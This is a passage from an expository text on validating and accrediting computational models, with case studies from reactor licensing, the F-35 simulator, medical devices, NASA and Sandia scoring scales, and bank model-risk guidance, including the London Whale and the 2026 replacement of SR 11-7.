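Many analysts now use a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. They draw a value for every uncertain input at random, run the code, and repeat. Let T₉₅ be the temperature that 95% of all such runs would stay below. Nobody knows T₉₅, but each run has a 95% chance of falling below it. The chance that all n runs do so is 0.95ⁿ, and the chance that at least one run is higher is

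1 − 0.95ⁿ

If any run is higher than T₉₅, the highest run is too. The probability that at least one run is higher is 94.9% with 58 runs and 95.2% with 59, so the highest of 59 runs is an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. If that run reaches 1,950 °F, the analyst can report that the temperature meets the 2,200 °F limit. The engineer used the same arithmetic when she checked 59 ordinary stops, but she was observing a real robot, not a program.

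The number 59 doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain or on the shape of the distribution. Varying 50 inputs takes no more computing time than varying five, so an analyst doesn't have to leave out the less important ones.

The highest of 59 runs lies at about the 98th percentile on average, but the temperature can differ considerably from one set of 59 to another. The second highest of 93 runs provides the same confidence and usually varies less. An analyst must also choose the number of runs beforehand. Someone who did five sets of 59 and reported the lowest of the five maximums would have about a 22% chance of reporting a temperature below T₉₅, instead of 5%.

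The regulation limits oxidation and hydrogen as well as temperature. If all 59 runs meet all three limits, the analyst can still claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible runs would do so, because a run that meets all three counts as a single success. The usual extension of Wilks's method requires 124 runs if the analyst wants to quote upper bounds on the three quantities that together enclose 95% of runs.

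### Errors that more runs cannot reveal

The 95% refers to possible runs of the code, with inputs drawn from the analyst's distributions. Suppose these distributions make the peak temperature vary normally around 1,800 °F with a standard deviation of 150 °F. The 95th percentile is then about 2,047 °F. But if the analyst has made the input ranges too narrow and the standard deviation should be 300 °F, the true 95th percentile is about 2,293 °F, and 9% of accidents would exceed the 2,200 °F limit. There would still be about an 80% chance that all 59 runs stay below the limit, because their inputs come from the analyst's narrow ranges. Thousands of runs would only estimate the 2,047 °F figure more precisely.

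BEMUSE, an international benchmark organised through the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, examined how much such choices matter. Teams simulated the same experiment, a large pipe break in the small test reactor LOFT, and put uncertainty bands around their results. The bands differed considerably in width, largely because the teams had treated different inputs as uncertain and given them different ranges. In a later benchmark, PREMIUM, teams derived input ranges from tests on one rig and used them to predict tests on another. Several teams' bands did not contain the new measurements. Much of this work applied Wilks's formula correctly, so the problems came from the inputs and the physics rather than the sampling.

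A missing phenomenon also affects every run. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria* reports that research had identified new ways in which cladding becomes brittle during an accident, so the gap was in the limits as well as the models. A calculation could predict the oxidation perfectly and show that it stayed below the 17% limit, yet not establish that the cladding would survive. Citing tests with bundles of fuel rods, Mark Leyse petitioned the NRC to change the criteria and the models, but the agency denied the petitions in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*.

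Any mistake in the code also affects all 59 runs. The regulation requires operators to report mistakes. They have 30 days to report a change or error that is "significant", meaning that it alters the peak temperature by more than 50 °F. Operators must add up the sizes of smaller errors regardless of sign. If one correction raises the temperature by 30 °F and another lowers it by 30 °F, the result is unchanged, but the total is 60 °F and the operator must report it. This is a sensible precaution because errors that cancel in one accident may not cancel in another.

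### US rules in late 2026

Both routes remain in force. The eCFR text of July 2026 still contains the 2,200 °F temperature limit and the 17% oxidation limit, although NRC staff asked the commissioners to approve revised criteria in NRC's *Draft Final Rule* (2016). Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC in 2022 to remove both limits, and it refused in July 2025.

The proposed rule of July 2026 would change much more. Power Magazine describes a 553-page package of 17 measures, which may be the most consequential overhaul of reactor licensing in a generation. One measure would give applicants an alternative to 50.46 that divides pipe breaks by size. In a pressurised-water reactor, the dividing line would be the diameter of the largest pipe attached to the main cooling loop. That pipe is typically 12 to 14 inches across, compared with about 30 inches for the main loop's pipes.

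For breaks up to that size, a realistic analysis would still have to show a 95% probability of meeting the criteria. For larger breaks, analysts could assume normal operating conditions, available offsite power and no other equipment failure at the same time, and they would not have to allow for uncertainty. The 2,200 °F limit would move into guidance, where applicants could more easily justify a different figure.

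The NRC justifies the weaker standard on the grounds that large breaks are rare. It based the dividing line on a frequency of one break per 100,000 reactor-years. If a nominal calculation comes out exactly at the limit and the errors are symmetrical, about half of such accidents would exceed the limit. That would be one in 200,000 reactor-years, compared with one in two million if only 5% exceeded it. Whether the difference is acceptable depends on how far the frequency can be trusted, and it can't be measured directly. The few ruptures on record in this kind of equipment were in pipes less than 2 inches across. The NRC relied on expert judgement, which it recently checked against fracture calculations, newer operating experience and further expert consultation. It found the old estimates still adequate, but it would require each plant to show that they apply there.

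Operators who no longer have to design around the largest break could improve safety by adjusting their emergency systems to deal better with smaller, more likely breaks. They could also raise the reactor's power, which might increase the risk, but the proposal would limit any such increase.

Another measure would make it easier for operators to change their models. At present, an operator generally needs approval for a new method unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the method for that use. This can discourage operators from replacing a crude, pessimistic model with a more accurate one. Under the proposal, an operator could set up a programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification for a particular method. Once the NRC had approved the programme, the operator could change the method without further approval, provided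 the new version passed the programme's tests. The NRC would then judge how an operator tests its models instead of examining every model, so a weakness in the approved tests could let through several bad models in succession. The NRC rejects a single generic programme because reactors and their physics differ too much.

The July package was still a proposal in early December. The 2025 executive order behind it also led to a separate rule, which became the first major change to reactor regulations completed under that order, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule lets companies support an application for a commercial reactor with test data from government demonstration reactors. They must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and the NRC will still evaluate the commercial plant independently.

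## Accrediting a model for a particular use

The engineer can report how far her predictions have been from the robot's measured stops, but somebody still has to decide whether the company may rely on her predictions. Accreditation is an authority's official decision that a model is acceptable for a specific use. Whoever makes that decision has to answer for the consequences. Validation provides evidence about the model's accuracy, but the decision also depends on things that measuring the robot can't settle, such as how much harm an error would do.

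The same evidence can be enough to accredit a model for one use but not for another. Suppose the engineer's predictions were within 5 cm in all twenty new stops from 2 m/s. Her director might accredit the model for planning how many robots fit in an aisle, but refuse to accredit it for setting a safe distance from people. Twenty good predictions show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 14% of predictions for such stops will miss by more than 5 cm.

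### Who accredits a military simulation

The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) requires the parts of the US military to accredit each model they use for a "specific intended use". The statement of that use must name the kind of problem, how the user will apply the model and the type of output. For the robot, it might read "to decide whether an unloaded robot can stop within 0.8 m, by one calculation per aisle, reported as a distance".

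The department also separates the power to accredit a model from the power to declare it accurate. Each military service has the final say on whether models represent its own forces accurately, and the Defense Intelligence Agency does for foreign forces. A Navy official could therefore accredit a simulated battle for the Navy's use, but the agency would judge whether the enemy in it was realistic.

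For weapons tests, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) divides the work among four parties. The model's manager develops, verifies and validates it. The manager of the weapons programme pays for the live tests and schedules them. An operational test agency, which tests weapons under realistic conditions, decides whether to accredit the model. For major programmes, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) then reviews the reports and independently analyses the results. Because the model's developers also validate it, the test agency and DOT&E provide the checks on their work.

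The test agency has to set its acceptance criteria at the start, before anyone knows how well the model will perform. Nobody may validate a model with data used to "create, fit, or train it", which rules out the engineer's ten calibration stops. Where live data are missing, Oliver and colleagues recommend extrapolating from physical laws. Analysts may sometimes do this, but they have to quantify the uncertainty. The test agency may also refuse to accredit the model for conditions without live data.

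The written record of an accreditation decision must identify the version of the model, its intended use, the acceptance criteria, the sources of data, the known limitations and risks, and the person or organisation that made the decision. The Department of Defense's *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) for Models and Simulations* (2008) provides templates for four documents: a plan and a report for verification and validation, and a plan and a report for accreditation. Different groups normally write them at different times.

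### The F-35 simulator

Before the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 fighter, testers had to find out how it would perform in combat. They flew many of the required missions, some against emulators of enemy radars. But 64 trials required dense defences that included the newest threats, and no open-air range had these, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, part of its report for 2021. Eleven were defences against enemy aircraft, 22 were against cruise missiles, and 31 were attacks on enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defences. Pilots would fly the 64 trials in the Joint Simulation Environment, a set of networked simulators at a naval air station in Maryland.

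As early as 2010, *Joint Strike Fighter*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), listed reliance on a "largely unproven and unaccredited" network of laboratories and simulation models among the programme's technical challenges. In 2015 the programme office moved work on the simulator from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, to a government team. The office expected the new simulator to be finished in 2017, but the schedule slipped by nearly a year in each of the next six years. DOT&E reported that the team had underestimated the work needed to integrate and accredit such a complex simulator, which included Lockheed Martin's own digital model of the aircraft.

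GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* reports that the programme office determined in August 2020 that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35's capabilities. Three research institutions examined the project and concluded in May 2021 that it needed more money and staff. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was buying up to 152 aircraft a year. GAO warned in April 2022 that the Pentagon would own a third of its planned F-35s before deciding on full-rate production, and that faults found late could be expensive to fix in aircraft already built. By then, the decision was more than ten years late, which GAO attributed largely to the simulator.

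The team validated the simulator by comparing its components, and the simulated aircraft as a whole, with data from F-35 flight tests. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) analysed individual systems and the aircraft's sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one picture. Such comparisons can show that a simulated radar detects targets from too far away, but they can't directly test a whole battle against threats that were never on the test range. The 64 trials therefore lay at least partly outside the validation domain.

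The impasse ended after the operational testers changed their approach in late 2022. According to the Air Force's test centre, AFOTEC, they recommended a "non-traditional" process, joined the verification and validation team and took over managing the whole simulator project. An executive committee accredited the simulator on 1 September 2023, about eight years after the government took charge of it, and pilots finished the last trial on 21 September. Bringing in the testers probably helped, since they knew what evidence they needed. It also weakened the separation of roles, because the people recommending accreditation had helped to produce the evidence for it.

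DOT&E reported that the simulator still had 65 known deficiencies against its requirements when the trials began. The accreditation could still be right, because the requirements may have covered more than these trials needed. DOT&E later described the process as thorough and said that the simulator had supplied the final 42% of the required mission trials. It added that the accreditation was a baseline that the programme must update as the aircraft and other weapons change.

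The public record shows who accepted the simulator and when, but not how accurate it was, so outsiders cannot check whether the deficiencies mattered. DOT&E issued its highly classified report on the tests in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, questioned in *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* whether Congress had the access it needed to challenge the decision.

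### Matching the evidence to the risk

The Defense Department wants the effort put into accreditation to reflect the risk of using a model, but it lets each part of the military work out how. Medical device manufacturers have a more explicit method, which ASME published in 2018 as its standard V&V 40. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drew on it for guidance in 2023.

The manufacturer first states the question it has to answer, for example whether an implant will break. It then defines the context of use, which covers what the model will do to help answer the question and what other evidence will be available. The model's risk depends on its influence, meaning how much the answer relies on the model rather than on other evidence, and on the consequence of a wrong answer, especially for the patient. A riskier use calls for more thorough verification, validation and analysis of uncertainty.

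In an example published in 2019, Morrison and colleagues applied the method to a centrifugal blood pump. The spinning rotor can tear red blood cells, so the question was whether the damage would be acceptable. They considered the same flow model for two uses of the pump. In the first, the pump replaces the heart's work during bypass surgery, which takes hours. In the second, it supports a failing heart for longer, so damage to the blood could do more harm. The second use therefore needs stronger evidence, though the equations and code are the same. Laboratory tests with blood can provide data for validating the model. They also reduce the model's influence on the decision if the manufacturer also uses them to answer the question directly.

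The 2023 guidance covers models based on physical or biological mechanisms, but not stand-alone machine learning. In January 2025 the FDA issued a draft that extends the same reasoning to AI models used to support decisions about drugs. The draft sets out seven steps, from defining the question and the context of use to deciding whether the model is adequate.

In one of the draft's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which patients don't need monitoring in hospital. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high. In another, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug. An error could still harm a patient, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials independently, so the model's influence and overall risk are lower. A company whose evidence falls short can collect more or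 add other checks so that the decision depends less on the model.

Another check reduces the risk only if it can catch the model's mistakes. If the engineer checked her stopping distances with a second program that also assumed a dry floor, her director might judge that the model had less influence on the decision, but neither program would show the danger on a wet floor.

### Two ways of grading the evidence

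A director judging a long technical report may want a summary. Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering work on US nuclear weapons, developed one called the Predictive Capability Maturity Model. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) scores six elements of a modelling project from 0 to 3. A 0 means that people relied on judgement alone, and a 3 means that they made a formal assessment which independent reviewers examined.

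NASA developed its scale in response to the Columbia accident. In its current standard, NASA (2024) scores eleven factors from 0 to 4. Five describe the model at release, and six describe a particular set of results.

| Subject | Sandia's elements | NASA's factors |
|---|---|---|
| Detail and physics of the model | Geometry; physics and materials | No separate factor |
| Code and numerical error | Code verification; solution verification | Verification |
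| Comparison with measurements | Validation | Validation |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | One combined element | Uncertainty; robustness of results |
| Origin of the data | No separate element | Development data; input data |
| Similarity to earlier uses | No separate element | Use assessment |
| Review by other experts | Part of the higher levels | Review of development; review of use |
| Management of the work | Part of code verification | Management of development; management of use |

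At level 1 of NASA's validation factor, only the concept behind the model has passed a check. Level 2 requires the model to agree well with data from a similar system, level 3 with data from the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 with data from the real system in its real environment across its full range of operation. A model of the robot tested only against data from a laboratory floor could not reach level 4 for a warehouse.

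The use assessment covers extrapolation. To score 4, a new use must lie within the validation domain and be nearly identical to earlier uses. Columbia's engineers applied Crater, the formula for debris damage, so far beyond its earlier uses that the new use could have scored at most 1. That score might have been harder to overlook than the warning in their slides, though nobody can know whether it would have changed the decision.

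NASA sets the minimum acceptable scores according to how critical the model is. Much as for medical devices, this depends on the consequence of a wrong decision and how much the model influences that decision. The model's influence is negligible if ample flight data exist for the real system in its real environment. The revised handbook, NASA (2026), adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

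Both organisations discourage users from combining the scores into one number. In Sandia's worked example, the six scores are 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their average, 0.83, hides the fact that nobody has estimated the numerical error or the uncertainty. Managers often demand a summary anyway, so Oberkampf and colleagues suggest always giving the minimum and maximum along with the average.

### Whether higher scores mean better predictions

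In 2008, NASA asked its ten centres whether they agreed with the proposed standard, and five did not. *The NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* (Zang, 2010) lists their main complaints, which were that the scope was unclear, the paperwork was heavy, NASA should issue guidance instead of requirements, and the standard should not include a qualitative scale. Staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory wanted to review a model's numerical results rather than its levels on the scale. NASA's centres were happy to impose the standard on contractors but very reluctant to follow it in their own work.

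The complaint about paperwork is partly justified. In the current standard, four of the eleven factors grade reviews and management, and two others depend heavily on whether people can trace the data to its source. An organisation could raise its scores on all six by keeping better records and arranging more reviews, without changing the model's predictions.

NASA replied that the scale "does not purport to measure credibility". It grades the results and the rigour of the work behind them, on the premise that more rigorous work deserves more trust, all else being equal. Lockheed Martin estimated that compliance would add about 1% to the cost of its modelling projects. But it already had well-developed procedures, so the figure is weak evidence of the cost to a less organised team.

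Sandia's developers make a similar concession. Oberkampf and colleagues found that users often took a rising score to mean that predictions had become more accurate. They expect accuracy and scores to rise together in most cases, but not all. Suppose analysts discover that variation in the strength of welded joints has a large effect on a component. The score for uncertainty rises from 0 to 1 and the accuracy of the predictions does not change, but the decision maker now knows about a risk that nobody had estimated, which is a benefit that a measure of accuracy alone would miss.

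The two scales also differ in what a high validation score implies. At Sandia, a team can earn a 3 by measuring its model's accuracy thoroughly, even if the model is inaccurate. NASA's higher levels require the model to "compare favorably" with data, so a high score implies some accuracy under the conditions tested. Each project has to set its own criteria for a favourable comparison, but the minimum is that the uncertainty intervals of prediction and measurement overlap. Unless the project sets a stricter criterion, imprecise measurements could raise a model's score, just as they can improve its result on a validation metric.

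Scores are a poor guide to accuracy if different assessors would score the same work differently. Sandia revised its scale twice, but Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013) report in *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* that concerns persisted about significant inconsistencies between assessments and about the assessments' apparent lack of impact. They revised the scale again and included a more consistent way of questioning the experts.

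No published study seems to compare the scores of many models with their later errors. Such a study would be hard to do, because organisations put the most effort into models of events they can't test, such as accidents with nuclear weapons. The case for the scales therefore rests on the plausible idea that careful work exposes more mistakes, and on users' experience. Swiler and Knupp, in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, call Sandia's scale a communication tool that must come with a discussion of the supporting evidence. A director who sees a 3 for validation should still ask how many centimetres the predictions were off by, and on which floors.

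## Independent challenge of models in banks

An official can make a sound decision about a model only if someone has looked hard for its faults. In banks, the people best placed to find those faults may earn more if they find none, because a model that makes risks appear smaller lets a bank lend or trade more with the same capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, US regulators asked banks to assign people with no stake in a model to challenge it.

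### Predicted and actual losses

A mortgage-backed security pays investors from the repayments on thousands of home loans. Banks divided each security into layers called tranches. Investors in the top tranche were paid first, and those at the bottom took the first losses. The lower tranches were hard to sell, so banks pooled them into a new security, a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and divided that into tranches too. Rating agencies gave their best rating, triple-A, to about 80% of the new tranches. FCIC's *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the official US inquiry into the crisis, explains that the agencies relied on diversification, believing that if one security failed, a second was very unlikely to fail at the same time.

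An invented example shows how much depends on that belief. A CDO holds ten securities, and its top tranche loses money only if at least five fail. In nine years out of ten, house prices hold up and each security has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. In the tenth year, prices crash and that chance rises to 55%. The top tranche then has about a 7.4% chance of a loss in a given year, or 1 in 14. An analyst with data only from good years would see a 5% failure rate and no sign that failures cluster, so she would put the chance of a loss at about 1 in 16,000.

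The real errors were also very large. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that the rating agency Standard & Poor's had estimated a 0.12% chance that a triple-A CDO would default within five years. By its own later figures, about 28% defaulted, more than 200 times the estimated rate. Moody's, its main rival, gave triple-A ratings to 9,029 mortgage-backed securities in 2006 alone, according to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. The FCIC found that 83% of the mortgage securities rated triple-A that year were later downgraded.

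Banks also misjudged their trading losses. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. *Exceptions to the rule* notes that at the 99% level, a bank should expect two or three such days a year. The Swiss bank UBS reported 29 in 2007. If its model had been right and the days independent, the chance of ten or more would have been about 0.03%.

O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, found a similar pattern at large US banks. The banks' VaR figures were too high before and after the crisis, but during it, losses exceeded VaR far too often and on days close together. A comparison of forecasts with outcomes in 2006 would therefore have given no warning. The crisis does not fully explain these failures. The 2014 version of the study, *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, also tried GARCH models,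 which raise their estimate of volatility soon after large price movements. With these models, losses exceeded VaR less often during the crisis, and the days when they did were not clustered.

### Wrong models, misused models and incentives

The correlation assumption was wrong, but other failures came from how people used the results. VaR does not measure how large the losses on the worst days will be, so a manager who treats it as the most a bank can lose is misusing it, even if the figure is accurate. Many investors likewise relied on ratings instead of examining the mortgages. Wing Chau, who ran two firms that managed CDOs, told the FCIC that he had relied on the rating agencies. Michael Lamont, who had helped run Deutsche Bank's CDO business, said it was not his job to decide whether the agencies' models had the right assumptions.

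Nearly everyone involved had a financial reason not to question the models. Bankers, CDO managers and rating agencies earned fees that grew with the volume of deals. Moody's revenue from rating complex products rose 523% between 1998 and 2007. The US Senate subcommittee report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* lists the agencies' drive for market share and pressure from investment banks among the causes of the inaccurate ratings, along with poor models and too few staff.

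There is some statistical evidence that incentives affected ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *Credit Rating Crisis 2009*, found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if issuers shopped around for the most lenient agency. But more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, which left less room for shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz put much of the blame on models that ignored how defaults rise together across an economy, though they call their evidence for this anecdotal.

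Incentives also can't easily explain why banks such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept so many of the supposedly safest tranches. The FCIC says these banks had believed their own models, and they suffered some of the largest losses. An executive whose bonus was paid before the losses might not have cared, but a bank that knew the tranches were dangerous would probably have sold them. Incentives seem to better explain why so few people questioned the models than why the models were wrong. The FCIC concluded that the crisis came from human action and inaction, not from "computer models gone haywire".

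### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It became the standard reference for US banks and is usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into estimates. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on model outputs that are "incorrect or misused", so a correct model can still carry a high risk if it is misused.

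The central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It requires incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers lack the incentive if their bonus depends on the trading desk, the competence if they can't follow the mathematics, and the influence if managers can ignore their objections. The guidance warns that a model's users are a poor substitute for independent reviewers, because they are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them.

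Validation has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data. For a CDO model, they might have asked how many of the data came from a period of falling house prices.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** Once the model is in use, they check that its data and code are still correct, compare its results with those of other models, and record how often users override it.
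- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare forecasts with what actually happened. One form of this, back-testing, uses a period that played no part in developing the model.

Since the second part includes checking the code, banks use "validation" to cover both what engineers call verification and what they call validation. A bank can therefore report that it has validated a model without making clear which of the two checks it did thoroughly.

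The guidance does not accept data held back during development as a replacement for back-testing. This is sensible because if a developer sets aside a random fifth of the loans made in boom years, those loans contain no crash either. The guidance also urges caution about pessimistic adjustments. Choosing an extreme point on a distribution isn't conservative if the distribution is wrong, which was also the weakness of the 59-run method in reactor licensing.

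Validators should generally have no part in developing or using the model. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model until it has fixed them, or should use it only under very tight constraints.

### The London Whale

Events at JPMorgan Chase tested SR 11-7 nine months after it was issued. In 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. The positions were so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale.

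In January the office had exceeded its VaR limits for several days. At the end of the month it switched to a new VaR model, and its reported VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. According to the Senate subcommittee, which investigated this loss too, the face value of the portfolio tripled to $157 billion by the end of March.

JPMorgan's own inquiry, published in January 2013, found that staff ran the new model by copying data by hand from one spreadsheet to another. One spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 90 to 110, the change is 20% of the average but only 10% of the sum. The mistake probably halved the measured volatility, and so reduced the VaR. It was one of several errors, so it may not account for the whole fall. A hand calculation would have exposed the mistake, which resembles the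 programmer's slip that made the robot's stopping distance half as long as it should have been.

JPMorgan had a separate model review group. The group knew that the process was manual and asked the office to automate it, but approved the model before the office had done so, and the office never finished the work. The group also did little back-testing. The traders' side pressed for quick approval of the model, which would put the office back within its limits. In SR 11-7's terms, the reviewers may have had the competence to find the error, but they did not use their influence to block the model until it was fixed. The reported risk fell by half with no fall in the positions, which was itself a reason to examine the model more closely.

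A correct model might not have prevented the loss. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly responded by raising the limits or ignoring the breaches. The faulty model suppressed one of several warnings. In May JPMorgan returned to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

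One failure shows that a bank with a review group and written standards can still let a faulty model through when the business side wants it. We can't tell from one failure how often the guidance works, because banks have no reason to announce the bad models their reviewers stopped.

### Whether banks' own models understate risk

The best evidence on incentives comes from Germany, where the international rules known as Basel II took effect in 2007. These rules let a bank use its own estimates of default probability to calculate how much capital it needed. Banks moved their loans to this system one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank calculated capital for some loans with its model and for others with fixed percentages.

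Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig compared the two groups of loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Where capital depended on the estimates, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had predicted. The researchers found no such gap for the other loans. The recession can't easily explain the difference, because both groups went through it at the same banks. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans with understated risk, which suggests that they knew those loans were riskier than their models implied.

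The value-at-risk (VaR) figures that O'Brien and Szerszeń studied were too high in calm years, so banks do not always understate risk to save capital. One possible reason is that trading losses appear the next day, and regulators raise a bank's capital requirement if losses exceed VaR too often. Loans can take years to default, so optimism about them is harder to catch. Even for trading, *Is there a "good" Measure of Market Risk during a Financial Crisis?* (2013) concludes that the penalties seem too weak to push banks towards the most reliable model.

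### The replacement of SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps effective challenge, the three parts of validation and the warning that a sound model can be misused. The agencies also ask banks to match their effort to a model's materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much business relies on it. The table draws on both texts and on a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

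| | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with assets of $1 billion or more | Banks with assets over $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that applies theory to turn data into estimates | Only complex methods; simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules don't count |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Independence | Validators generally should not develop or use the model | Rigour of the review matters, not organisational structure |
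| Checks on computer code | Described in detail | Not described in detail |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face "supervisory criticism" merely for not complying with it. Under a footnote, regulators can still act against violations of law, or "unsafe or unsound practices", that result from poor management of model risk.

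Supporters argue that examiners and banks had come to treat SR 11-7 as a list of requirements. Orrick reports complaints that this was a particular burden on community banks. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency had already had to tell these banks that they did not need to validate every model annually. The old guidance may also have been more than advice in legal terms. The Government Accountability Office had concluded that it was a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker.

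Flexibility could help a bank that spends its reviewers' time on trivial models, but the London Whale is a reason to worry about some of the changes. JPMorgan is far above the $30 billion threshold, and a VaR model would still count as a model. But the error was in spreadsheet arithmetic, and SR 26-2 has little on checking code. SR 26-2 also lets a bank use a model before validation is complete if it has an "urgent business need", provided that the bank attends more closely to the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on its use. A trading desk that has exceeded its limits could easily describe its need for a new model as urgent. SR 11-7 also allowed early use, but the reasons it gave as examples were practical, such as a shortage of data.

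### Generative and agentic AI

The regulators excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine-learning models remain covered. A second opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the exclusion, arguing that nobody can fully validate a system before deployment if its vendor keeps changing it and its users keep finding new tasks for it. A bank that waits for validation may also leave itself open to attackers who adopt the technology sooner.

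The first article agrees that the old framework fitted these systems badly but objects that the regulators removed it without a replacement. When several agents work in sequence, each one's output becomes the next one's input, so a mistake can spread. The difficulty of validating a system in advance is a good argument for monitoring it more and setting tighter limits on what it may do, rather than for scrutinizing it less.

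*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that examiners had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners.

On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners, mainly covering generative and agentic systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for all AI (OCC, 2026). The framework bases risk on the consequences of failure and on how much authority the bank gives the system, rather than on technical sophistication. A simple agent that can initiate payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory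 Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework also suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. But the framework sets no requirements for banks and lets them adapt the independence of their checks to each use.

Critics want firmer rules. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank. Those policies matter here because SR 26-2 leaves so much to the regulators' general powers.

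### Markets that react to their models

Unlike a warehouse floor, a market can change in response to a model that many people use. CDO managers came to buy virtually all the BBB-rated tranches of mortgage-backed securities, and the FCIC concluded that without this demand, lenders would have had less reason to push so hard to make loans. The ratings that made CDOs attractive thus encouraged riskier lending than the agencies had seen in their data, so even a model that fitted the old loans perfectly could have been wrong about the new ones.

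The market reacted again when the agencies corrected their ratings. In January 2008 Standard & Poor's downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 mortgage-backed securities and 1,900 CDOs in one day. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that this set off sales of securities that had lost their investment-grade status.

VaR limits can have a similar effect. Suppose a bank has a VaR limit of $25 million and holds $1,000 million of shares whose price typically moves by 1% a day. If daily changes follow a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is 2.33 × 1% × $1,000 million, or about $23 million, which is within the limit. If volatility doubles to 2%, the bank can hold only $536 million and has to sell nearly half its shares. One bank might do this without affecting the price, but if many banks have similar models and limits, they all sell at once, and their sales could push volatility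 to 3%. Each bank then has to sell another $179 million. The banks' sales can make the market more volatile even though every model may have described it correctly at each step.

The London Whale's positions posed this problem within a single bank. A daily VaR calculated from past prices assumes that the bank's own trades won't move prices, which was unrealistic for a portfolio of $157 billion.

Using a model can also make it more accurate for a while. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) how the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options fitted prices in Chicago poorly at first. The fit improved as traders adopted the formula, then worsened after the crash of October 1987. A close match in the mid-1980s therefore partly reflected how widely traders used the formula.

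Back-testing can't show how a market will behave once a model is widely used, because the data come from a market in which fewer people used it. Under both versions of the US guidance, banks should consider risk across their models, including risk from shared assumptions and data, a problem similar to that of shared errors in climate models. But a bank's reviewers see only their own bank's models. A regulator would have to examine the models and limits of a dozen banks together to find out whether they would all sell the same shares on the same day.

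## How much confidence a conditional proof passes on

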